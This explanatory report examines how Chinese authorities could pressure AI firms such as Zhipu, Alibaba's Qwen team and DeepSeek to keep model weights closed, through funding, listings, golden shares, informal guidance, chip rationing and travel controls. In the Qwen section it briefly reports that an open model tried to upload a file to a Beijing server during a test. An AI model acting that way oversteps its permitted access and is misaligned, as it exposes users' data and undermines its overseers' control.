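State customers are another source of dependence. Local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned companies, according to The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, and its five largest customers provided 40% of total revenue. Public bodies were among its customers, and one of its products manages city buses. If a few big state buyers had gone to a competitor,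 Zhipu's revenue would soon have fallen noticeably. But withdrawing contracts after a model's release would not recall the published weights, so officials who wanted to prevent a release would have to make a believable threat beforehand.

MiniMax, with its app users and foreign investors, offers officials much less to threaten on either count.

### Limits on foreign investors

In 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology firms to refuse US capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. One of those people said the firms included Moonshot, which was then considering a listing. According to the account relayed in Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*,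 the start-up StepFun received the same guidance, and officials told ByteDance not to let existing shareholders sell to US investors without clearance. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and no Chinese official confirmed it, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

Beijing may also introduce new measures on who can fund domestic AI start-ups. Officials raised the idea at ministry-led meetings before July, according to one unnamed source in the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. In early June, the authorities tightened their control over overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

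The securities regulator also now wants companies to list in Hong Kong as Chinese-registered companies, as Zhipu did, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). MiniMax listed through a parent company in the Cayman Islands, a structure that foreign investors have traditionally favoured. If Moonshot lists, it may first have to give up any offshore structure.

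A start-up that can't take American money has to turn to Chinese technology groups, Gulf investors or Chinese venture funds. Much of the venture funds' money comes from the state. AVCJ's *China guidance funds* found around 2020 that state guidance funds were the largest group of investors in yuan funds, and one fund manager said there was no other choice. Each time Beijing closes off a foreign source, start-ups depend more on the remaining ones, and officials have some influence over nearly all of those.

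The approval requirement could be more useful to Beijing than the extra state shareholding. A start-up that wants an American investor must now ask the NDRC, which can delay its decision or attach conditions. Those could include keeping the company's next model closed. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this. TechNode reported that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were on Hugging Face by 5 November, more than six months after the company reportedly received the guidance.

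### What a stock market listing changes

Local governments' hold on Zhipu and MiniMax is, for the most part, already fading, because both companies are listed and can raise money from thousands of investors who have no link to any city government. Neither has to return to Zhuhai or Chengdu for money to pay for its next training run. Zhipu now plans to raise 15 billion yuan by selling shares in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). That is more than five times what the seven city funds ever paid, and at June's market value Zhipu would give up less than 2% of the company. In August, MiniMax asked shareholders in its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) to renew the board's general mandate, which normally lets a board issue new shares without a separate vote each time.

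Listed companies have not lost access to foreign money either. Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, barred American investors from its January listing, but in July it sold more shares on terms that let large US institutions buy. The reported NDRC guidance was about private funding rounds, so it may not cover shares sold in Hong Kong, or Zhipu may have got approval. Either way, the guidance is a bigger threat to Moonshot than to its listed competitors.

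Dilution matters less than it seems, because selling new shares shrinks the founders' percentage along with the cities'. The bigger change is that leverage is shifting from city governments to the securities regulator. Zhipu no longer needs a district fund, but its Shanghai share sale needs the same approvals as DeepSeek's listing. City governments want jobs and a rising share price, whereas the regulator answers to the central government and would be far more likely to help a ministry enforce a halt.

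A listing makes an order from Beijing harder to keep secret. Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose information that would move their share price. An instruction to end Zhipu's open releases would probably qualify, because investors have already shown that they care about them. Zhipu's managers could still delay one model and blame safety tests, and shareholders would struggle to tell whether Beijing had ordered the delay.

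## Alibaba, its state ties and the Qwen team

Regulators can put pressure on an AI start-up at a few points, such as its next funding round or stock market listing. They have many more ways to put pressure on Alibaba, which runs the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites, a cloud business, a maps app and a video service, and owns a third of the payments company Ant Group. Alibaba had more than 131,000 full-time employees in March 2026, and Qwen is a small part of the group. A ministry that wanted Alibaba to keep Qwen's next model private could threaten businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

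### Shares, partners and licences

Alibaba's parent is a Cayman Islands company with shares trading in New York and Hong Kong. The annual report that Alibaba (2026) filed in May lists no shareholder with 5% or more. The chairman, Joe Tsai, owns 1.5%, and the directors and senior executives together own 1.9%. State funds may well own some shares, since anyone can buy them on the market, but none is known to hold enough to affect a vote.

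Shareholders have a limited say over Alibaba's board. Eighteen senior insiders, known as the Alibaba Partnership, have the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders vote down a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Taking these rights away requires 95% of the votes cast. As of May, the partnership had nominated only four of the ten directors. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, has no executive job but sits on the five-person committee that proposes the nominees, and never has to stand for election to it.

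Beijing therefore can't control Alibaba through share ownership, any more than it can DeepSeek, but licences give it much more leverage. Chinese law restricts or bans foreign investment in many internet businesses, and Alibaba's parent is legally foreign. Alibaba therefore uses contracts to control separate, Chinese-owned companies that hold the licences for those businesses. This arrangement works only as long as Beijing tolerates it.

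In 2010 the central bank announced that payment companies would need a licence, and left the rules for foreign-owned companies until later. By Alibaba's account, its managers decided that its payment service, Alipay, had to be entirely Chinese-owned to be sure of getting one. Alibaba gave up its whole interest in Alipay in 2011, and Alipay got its licence that May. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, ended up with most of Alipay's parent, now Ant Group, so he may have had other reasons for the move. But the central bank's licensing requirement still changed who owned Alipay, though the bank bought no shares and issued no order naming the company.

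### Golden shares

A golden share usually gives its holder a board seat, a veto over important decisions, or both. The idea comes from media regulation. In 2017 the CAC told online news services to adopt "special management" shares, according to *China’s Use of Golden Shares*, a blog post by the data company Sayari. Firms have a reason to accept golden shares because they can help with getting licences for online news and video.

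Reuters reported the first two known cases at Alibaba in *China acquires ‘golden shares’ in two Alibaba units* (2023), carried by Inquirer Business. In September 2022 the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1% of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and appointed a director. A fund set up by the CAC then bought 1% of another subsidiary, Guangzhou Lujiao. Reuters dated that purchase to December 2022, but Bloomberg dated it to 4 January 2023 in *China’s government to take ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba, Tencent*, carried by the South China Morning Post. Also on 4 January, Lujiao gained a director with the same name as a CAC official.

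The state therefore seems to have got a seat on each company's board, but it is unclear whether it also got a veto. The legal scholar Angela Zhang says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that similar stakes in Sina and ByteDance came with veto rights. The Lujiao stake may too, but the reported registry entries show only the stake and the new director.

Neither stake appears to involve Qwen. The Financial Times, which first reported the Lujiao stake, said Beijing wanted tighter control over content on Youku and the web browser UCWeb. The registry lists Lujiao's main business as "research and experimentation", which could describe an AI lab, but Bloomberg calls it a digital media company. A Lujiao director has no vote on what Alibaba's model developers publish. He could complain to Alibaba's management about an open release, but a CAC official can do that without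 a board seat.

A golden share in whichever company develops the Qwen models would be different, particularly if it carried a veto over releases. The company registry would show the stake but might not show the veto.

### The party committee

A party committee is the Communist Party's organisation inside a workplace. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. Alibaba has had a committee for years. People's Daily, the party's newspaper, revealed in 2018 that Ma is a party member.

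These committees have much more formal power in state-owned companies, where they discuss major decisions before the board does. In a private firm, the party's constitution gives the committee the job of promoting party policy, encouraging the firm to obey the law and leading the trade union. These rules do not give the committee the right to approve products. Its known activities are mostly recruiting members, running study sessions and keeping in touch with local party officials.

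The committees could also report on managers and pass on secret orders, as many outsiders suppose, since they have their own channel to the party and senior managers often belong to them. But there is no public evidence that Alibaba's committee has ever decided whether to release a Qwen model. Beijing would not need it to, because officials can talk to the company directly. In 2026, MOFCOM met with the companies, including Alibaba, to discuss limits on overseas access. A committee would probably be more useful to Beijing for learning about a release early, or for making sure that staff took an instruction seriously.

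In 2019 Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, announced that it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba. The city said the officials would help the companies resolve problems with the government. An official in that position would also hear a lot about the company's plans.

### The crackdown of 2020 to 2023

In October 2020 Ant was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. It expected to raise about $34 billion, the most of any share sale in history. Then Ma gave a speech in Shanghai attacking Chinese financial regulation. On 2 November four regulators summoned him and Ant's two top executives, and officials published draft rules that would make online lenders put up more of their own money. Shanghai's stock exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Press reports based on unnamed officials said Xi Jinping had made the decision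 himself.

| Date | What happened | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, and the Hong Kong sale stopped too | Control over listings, with new lending rules as the stated reason |
| April 2021 | The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for making merchants sell only on its sites | Competition law |
| April 2021 | The central bank told Ant to become a financial holding company under its supervision | Financial licensing |
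| September 2021 | Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan for "common prosperity", Xi's campaign against inequality | No legal order; political pressure |
| January to December 2023 | Ma gave up control of Ant | No published order; probably pressure from financial supervisors |
| July 2023 | Financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and said it had fixed most of its problems | Financial law |

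The fine on Alibaba was 4% of its 2019 sales in China. Alibaba could easily afford it and did not appeal. The exchange needed only a day to stop Ant's listing, which did far more damage, and Ant has still not listed.

Ma's loss of control of Ant is harder to explain, because no regulator publicly told him to step back. He had controlled more than half of Ant's votes through two partnerships. Ant announced in January 2023 that he would be left with about 6%, and according to Alibaba's annual report, the partnerships completed the change that December. No single shareholder controls Ant now. The most likely explanation is that Ant wanted to make it easier to get regulators' approval for its restructured business, which it still needed at the time.

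The two golden shares played no part in this, because both came after the harshest measures, when officials were already easing off. State investors owned part of Ant and stood to make a lot of money from its planned listing, but regulators stopped it anyway. That suggests the cities' large paper gains on Zhipu may not protect its open releases.

The reconciliation took longer. In August 2024 the market regulator said that Alibaba had completed three years of corrections. In February 2025 Ma sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with private business leaders.

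Beijing had clear legal powers over lending, listings and monopolies, but its power over the publication of model weights is less settled. The crackdown therefore doesn't prove that a ministry could lawfully block a Qwen release, though it does show how much officials can hurt Alibaba through its other businesses. Withholding a model's weights would also be a much smaller concession than giving up Ant's listing, which was worth tens of billions of dollars, because Alibaba gives Qwen's open weights away. If officials privately asked it to keep one model closed, Alibaba would almost certainly agree rather than risk another fight.

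Such a request could also be easier to keep secret at Alibaba than at Zhipu, because Alibaba is so large that an instruction about one model might not matter enough to its investors to require an announcement.

### Who runs Qwen

Until March 2026 Qwen was part of Tongyi Lab, which reported to Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, resigned on 3 March, according to unnamed people cited in TechNode's *Qwen technical lead Lin Junyang leaves Alibaba, sources say* (2026). Yu Bowen, the head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left at about the same time. The head of Qwen's coding models had gone to Meta in January.

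Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted Lin's resignation on 5 March and said the company would keep its open-source strategy, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). He also took a direct role in model development. The same day, Alibaba told staff that Wu, Zhou and the group's chief technology officer would coordinate a new task force, Reuters reported in *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Alibaba put Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and several other AI teams into a new business group under Wu, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026).

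Alibaba reorganised again on 8 June, merging its model division with a second lab to form Token Foundry, which Wu runs directly, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026). Zhou became chief scientist and was to set up a new research institute. In September Alibaba chose Dayiheng Liu to lead the Qwen language models, according to two employees cited in The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. On 27 November the Qwen team denied a rumour that Yu's successor, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

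These reports describe Alibaba reorganising to make money from its models, and none says that officials pushed anyone out. DoNews' *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026), a commentary on Zhou's changing role, argues that Alibaba now cares less about who builds the best model and more about who can earn the most from it.

The changes make Qwen easier for Beijing to influence, whether or not Beijing had anything to do with them. Wu now runs the model unit as well as the whole group. If a regulator threatened the shopping or cloud business over a Qwen release, Wu would have to deal with the threat and could cancel the release himself.

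### Open and closed models

Alibaba has mixed open and closed models for years. The main pattern since 2025 is that small and medium-sized models are open, while most of the top "Max" models are closed:

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3 family, up to 235 billion parameters | April 2025 | Open |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Promised for the following week |
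| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Open |

Qwen3.8-Max was the exception. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model* that Alibaba previewed it in July without any weights. When Alibaba released the model on 3 August, it said it would publish the weights a week later, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*. Stan describes Qwen4-Max as a break with earlier, open flagships, which suggests that Alibaba did publish the Qwen3.8-Max weights. But that description is too broad, because both Max models from 2025 were closed, and Qwen4-Max was a return to that earlier practice.

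The timing could still look suspicious. MOFCOM's talks with Alibaba about limiting overseas access became public in July. From 16 October, companies had to register exports of listed AI technologies, and on 16 November Alibaba launched its flagship model without releasing the weights.

However, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, under the same rules. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max beats that model on coding, but its own charts show Kimi K3.1 ahead by 67.2 to 48.5 on one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Officials worried about dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to stop Alibaba and let Moonshot go ahead. They could have made a private request to Alibaba alone, but the July talks don't suggest that they did, since Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8-Max less than a month after the talks became public.

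Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and undercut Alibaba's price. Analysts cited in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* said open source had limited what Alibaba could earn from its API. In May the company told shareholders that its AI business had entered "full-scale commercialization", and that AI products made up 30% of its cloud revenue from outside customers. But open models also help that business by attracting developers who may later rent Alibaba's servers. Giving away the small models and charging for the largest is a sensible way to get some of the developers and some of the revenue.

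Safety may also have been a motive. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Alibaba put more emphasis on safety when it launched Qwen4-Max, and said it had removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks.

A secret government ban on publishing the weights of the largest models would produce the same mix of open and closed releases, so a closed Qwen4-Max is very weak evidence of an order. The evidence would be much stronger if Alibaba promised to publish a model's weights and then cancelled without a good explanation, or if several companies closed their flagships in the same week. MiniMax has promised to publish the weights of M4, which is larger than Qwen4-Max. If it does, an industry-wide limit on model size can't be the reason Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max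 closed.

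## Meetings with leaders and unwritten instructions

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier in January 2025 and its president a month later. The official accounts of the two meetings don't show that he has taken orders from them since, but they are too thin to rule it out. Officials do give technology companies unwritten instructions, and the best evidence of how well these work comes from a long dispute over chips.

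### The two meetings in early 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Premier Li Qiang held a meeting to get comments on a draft of the government work report, which the premier delivers to the national legislature each March. The guests were experts, entrepreneurs and people from education, science, culture, health and sport, according to *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua. The article named none of the business people and summed up their suggestions in two sentences. It reported Li's remarks on government spending, interest rates and innovation, and nothing about AI models.

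State television showed Liang at the meeting, looking young among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned companies, according to the Reuters article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, published by Fidelity. The meeting took place a week before R1 caused a worldwide sell-off in technology shares, so officials must have noticed DeepSeek before most foreign investors did.

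The premier holds this meeting every year. In January 2026, MiniMax's Yan Junjie was one of nine speakers. He was the second guest from an AI company, after Liang, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*.

Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025 was much grander. Three other members of the party's seven-man top committee attended, including Li. The heads of Huawei, BYD, Xiaomi, the robot maker Unitree, a chip designer and a farming group spoke, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025). Liang and Jack Ma were not among the speakers but sat in the front row with the founders of Tencent and CATL and the chairman of the dairy company Feihe, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, which worked out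 the seating from the footage.

The meeting was meant to restore confidence. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) called it a strong signal to private companies. Xi told the entrepreneurs that their difficulties were temporary, and promised easier financing and a crackdown on arbitrary fines and inspections, according to the translation in Geopolitechs. He also asked them to be patriotic and to bring their thinking into line with the party's view of the economy and the world, and said that companies of every kind had to obey the law. The official account contains nothing about publishing model weights.

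### What an invitation shows

An analyst at RIETI, a Japanese research institute, took Liang's attendance as a sign that the government had made AI a core part of national strategy. That seems right about Beijing's priorities, but it doesn't show that Xi or Li told Liang how to run DeepSeek. The chairman of Feihe, a milk powder company, sat in the same row, and nobody thinks Xi tells him how to make its products.

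Official accounts of such meetings leave a lot out, and someone could have spoken to Liang privately afterwards. DeepSeek's later behaviour is better evidence. The company kept publishing weights, including those of V4 in 2026, so any instruction Liang received about open releases at either meeting was not to stop them.

The meetings made it easier for a ministry official who wants something from DeepSeek to reach Liang, and they gave Liang a better idea of whom to call if a ministry gets in his way. He also has public standing to lose, which may make it harder for him to refuse a request.

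The honour gives a company little protection. Xi told entrepreneurs at a similar meeting in 2018 that they were "our own people", and he met business leaders again in July 2020 to encourage them. Less than four months later, the Shanghai exchange stopped Ant's share sale.

### How informal guidance works

Informal guidance is an instruction that officials give in a meeting or a call, without publishing a rule. It can take the form of a question. In the summer of 2025, the CAC, China's internet regulator, and other agencies called in Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller firms about their purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy American export rules. Officials asked why the companies needed Nvidia chips when they could buy Chinese ones, according to three unnamed people cited in Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20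 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report. The same people said nobody had ordered the companies to stop buying H20s, but managers could guess from the question that officials preferred Chinese chips.

The CAC announced on its website that it had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over claims that H20 chips could be tracked and switched off remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It did not announce its meetings with the Chinese buyers. Without a published text, Beijing can tell Washington that it has banned nothing, and can later drop the policy without admitting to a change.

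Secrecy also makes it hard to know what officials asked for. Reporters came away with three versions of that summer's meetings:

- Reuters' sources described questions and expressions of concern, but no order.
- Bloomberg's sources described official notices that discouraged the H20, mainly for government and national security work.
- The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether, at a meeting with more than a dozen firms.

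The regulatory news service MLex gave an account close to Bloomberg's in *China presses tech giants to cut back on Nvidia chips* (2025), and added that the industry ministry was involved. These reports could all be accurate if different agencies said different things to different companies. But anyone who read only one would have been misled about how firm the instruction was.

Companies usually comply with unwritten requests because they need the same officials for other things. The CAC clears their chatbots for public use, the NDRC approves their chip imports, and local governments decide on land and electricity for their data centres. Public bodies are also customers. Officials rarely need to make threats aloud, but a company that refuses a request may find months later that a permit is taking unusually long, with no explanation and no decision to appeal.

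The ministry talks on overseas access to Chinese models, which became public in July 2026, were also private conversations of this kind. An unwritten order to halt open releases would probably start the same way.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

AI companies use chips to train models and then to run them for users (inference). Training demands more of the hardware because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and one fault can interrupt the whole run.

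After R1's success, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Three people gave this account to the Financial Times, and Tom's Hardware relayed it in *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*. DeepSeek tried, but the Huawei chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow and Huawei's software was limited. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's data centres, but they never completed a fully successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. One source blamed the failed training for the model missing its planned May 2025 launch, although a shortage of Nvidia chips contributed.

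DeepSeek lost months trying to do what officials wanted, then gave up on the part that didn't work. Its next flagship, V4, seems to have ended up with the same division of labour. DeepSeek launched it in April 2026 with "full support" from Huawei's chips, according to Gordon's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, V4 was optimised for inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, but American officials assert that DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Unlike its report on V3, DeepSeek's technical report on V4 doesn't identify the training chips. If the Americans are right, DeepSeek followed the guidance only where the public could see it.

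There is no sign that officials punished DeepSeek for this. In early 2026 they reportedly gave it conditional approval to buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek reportedly gets China's approval to buy NVIDIA's H200 AI chips*. They may have accepted the compromise, since they wanted DeepSeek to build an excellent model as well as help Huawei. They also seem to have been willing to wait for V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reported that an account affiliated with the state broadcaster presented the delay as part of a strategic shift to Chinese chips.

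### Rationing Nvidia

The big internet companies also resisted, mostly by continuing to ask for Nvidia's chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* (2025) cites four people who said Alibaba and ByteDance were still keen on the chips in September 2025, weeks after the meetings about the H20. Two of the four said the companies wanted assurance that Nvidia was processing their H20 orders and were closely watching its plans for a more powerful chip.

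Officials responded by becoming more specific. That month the CAC asked companies including ByteDance and Baidu to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report cited in Gordon's *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (2025). Regulators later barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, two of its employees told The Information, according to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips* (LexisNexis). ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company.

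After Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, Beijing changed its instructions to companies several times. Officials first asked companies to suspend their purchase plans. A week later they told some companies that purchases would be approved only in special circumstances, such as for university research, according to two people cited in Liu's *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances*. But in January 2026 officials approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions they were still working out. A source cited in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* said the terms were so restrictive that the companies were not yet placing orders.

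By July the plan had shrunk to fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what companies had requested. Companies could use them only for training on public data, according to Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries that summer, about 10,000 chips each. Washington had cleared some Chinese firms to buy up to 100,000 each.

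Beijing also told the companies to keep most of the chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The city has only about 581 megawatts of data-centre capacity. At 700 watts per chip, 100,000 H200s would need 70 megawatts, or 12% of that capacity, before counting cooling and other equipment.

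The companies complied far more fully here than DeepSeek did over training, but they had little choice, because the NDRC approves H200 server orders case by case and a company can't openly import the chips without permission. This is closer to a licensing system with unpublished rules than to persuasion.

Companies that had an alternative to buying Chinese chips took it. Many rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report from December. Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas. Both companies made these plans after more than a year of pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips.

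They are now moving some of that money to Chinese suppliers because Washington tightened the rules on remote access in November. Tencent may move as much as half. The American restriction seems to have changed the companies' overseas spending more in a month than Beijing's guidance had in a year. The reported guidance was mainly about buying chips and using them in China, so the companies had been able to spend overseas, and avoid weaker models, without defying Beijing.

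The companies were avoiding large losses. Zhipu has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model since the American restrictions, and Moonshot has warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. When Chinese chips became more useful, companies needed less persuading to use them. After DeepSeek tuned V4 for Huawei's hardware, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026).

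### From chips to weights

Unwritten pressure led companies to experiment, accept delays and run models on Chinese chips, but not to give up Nvidia chips for training while they could still get them. Officials would probably have more success asking a company to keep one model's weights private.

If officials asked a company not to publish its weights, it would lose no performance by agreeing, because a closed model works as well as an open one. Officials could also check compliance in minutes by looking at Hugging Face, whereas people still disagree about which chips trained V4. DeepSeek had a good excuse for going back to Nvidia, because it had tried Huawei's chips and they had failed. A company that published its weights despite the request would have no such excuse.

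A permanent halt would be harder to run through private conversations. Companies would lose foreign developers and, in Zhipu's case, something its shareholders value, so they would look for workarounds equivalent to a data centre in Malaysia. They might publish a slightly smaller model, or release one through an affiliate abroad. If officials had said only that the most powerful models should stay closed, each company would have to guess which models that covered. Some would keep harmless models private to be safe, and others would test how much they could publish. A ban on publishing models above a certain capability would therefore need written rules fairly soon, even if it began with a phone call.

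### Companies' influence on officials

Access also lets companies lobby. Li held his meeting to collect suggestions, and Xi listened to six entrepreneurs before he spoke. On the day of Xi's meeting, leaders of the national legislature put a draft law promoting the private economy on the agenda for later that month. The draft predated the meeting, but Beijing evidently wanted entrepreneurs to see that it was listening.

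Alibaba and ByteDance may have lobbied successfully in the chip dispute. Chinese officials saw the H200 as an American attempt to make China dependent on Nvidia again, while the two companies hoped to buy it, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. The companies got fewer chips than they asked for, but more than officials were first willing to allow. When officials ask ByteDance why it needs Nvidia chips, the company also has a chance to make its case.

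But Beijing had its own reasons to relent. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* cites signs that Chinese chips could not meet the industry's computing needs. None of these reports describes a particular company changing a particular official's mind, so it is hard to say how much the lobbying mattered.

Official pressure on one company can also benefit another. Huawei sells the chips that officials wanted DeepSeek to use, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, was one of the six speakers at Xi's meeting. Beijing would probably have favoured Huawei anyway, because it wants to depend less on American technology. An argument over open releases could also divide the industry. Companies that sell closed models might welcome limits on rivals that give theirs away, while DeepSeek and MiniMax would have reason to object. Liang and Yan have already had a chance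 to put their case to the premier in person.

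## Control over people through travel approval and exit bans

Officials can also put pressure on the people who build the models. In 2025 they reportedly advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and by May 2026 some had to ask permission before going abroad. In September a new regulation explicitly stated that ministries can stop people who break technology export rules from leaving China. These measures raise the personal risk of defying an order and make it harder for a founder to move abroad, but they don't prevent anyone from publishing a model.

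### Four kinds of restriction

Press coverage often runs together four measures that work differently:

| Measure | Who imposes it | What happens if the person tries to leave anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Officials | They can board the plane, but may annoy someone they need later |
| Holding passports | The employer | They have no passport to show at the border |
| Prior approval | Government agencies | Unclear; it may depend on whether border officers have their name |
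| Exit ban | A ministry or another authority with the legal power | Border officers turn them back |

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that someone who travels without their employer's approval has usually broken only an internal rule, whereas border officers enforce an exit ban only after a competent authority has imposed it and notified them. Song and Guan were writing about public officials, but the distinction should also apply to employees of private companies, which have no power over the border. A ministry can still impose a ban on someone whose employer has approved the trip.

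### From advice to approval

Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but had not banned them from going. The early guidance on Nvidia chips was also advisory.

Other press accounts from early 2025 said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. The evidence that this spread to other companies is weak. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported in May 2026, citing Bloomberg, that private AI companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. But the only employers Bloomberg's article describes as holding passports are state-owned companies. The Next Web also said the controls at DeepSeek began "earlier this year", which conflicts with the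 2025 accounts. If DeepSeek did hold passports, it may have done so at officials' request or to protect its own secrets from competitors.

Bloomberg's article of 26 May 2026 is the main evidence that travel requires prior approval. Its unnamed sources said that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before any trip abroad. Officials had told some start-up founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. Some engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval.

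Officials choose people for the list by how much they matter to the country, not just by their rank or employer, according to the same sources. Changing jobs may therefore not get an engineer off the list. Bloomberg could not establish how many people the rule covered or how senior they had to be.

The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The report is still plausible because Beijing has controlled the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent academics and state company executives for years. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, described the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies as new.

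An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told Sing Tao Daily (*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批*, 2026) that staff with access to secrets, himself included, had been under travel restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. China's state secrets law requires people in secret-related posts to get approval before leaving the country, so officials could extend the system to AI developers by putting their jobs in that category. There is no public confirmation that they have done so.

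### Spouses and children

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, whose work officials consider critical to national security, now also need approval to travel, even for short trips, according to the summary by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. This is not a blanket ban on travel, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list.

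According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for relatives' trips. Officials plan to add more people to the list over time. 정's Korean article *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026) gives a similar account. These articles all summarise the same Bloomberg report, so they don't corroborate it independently.

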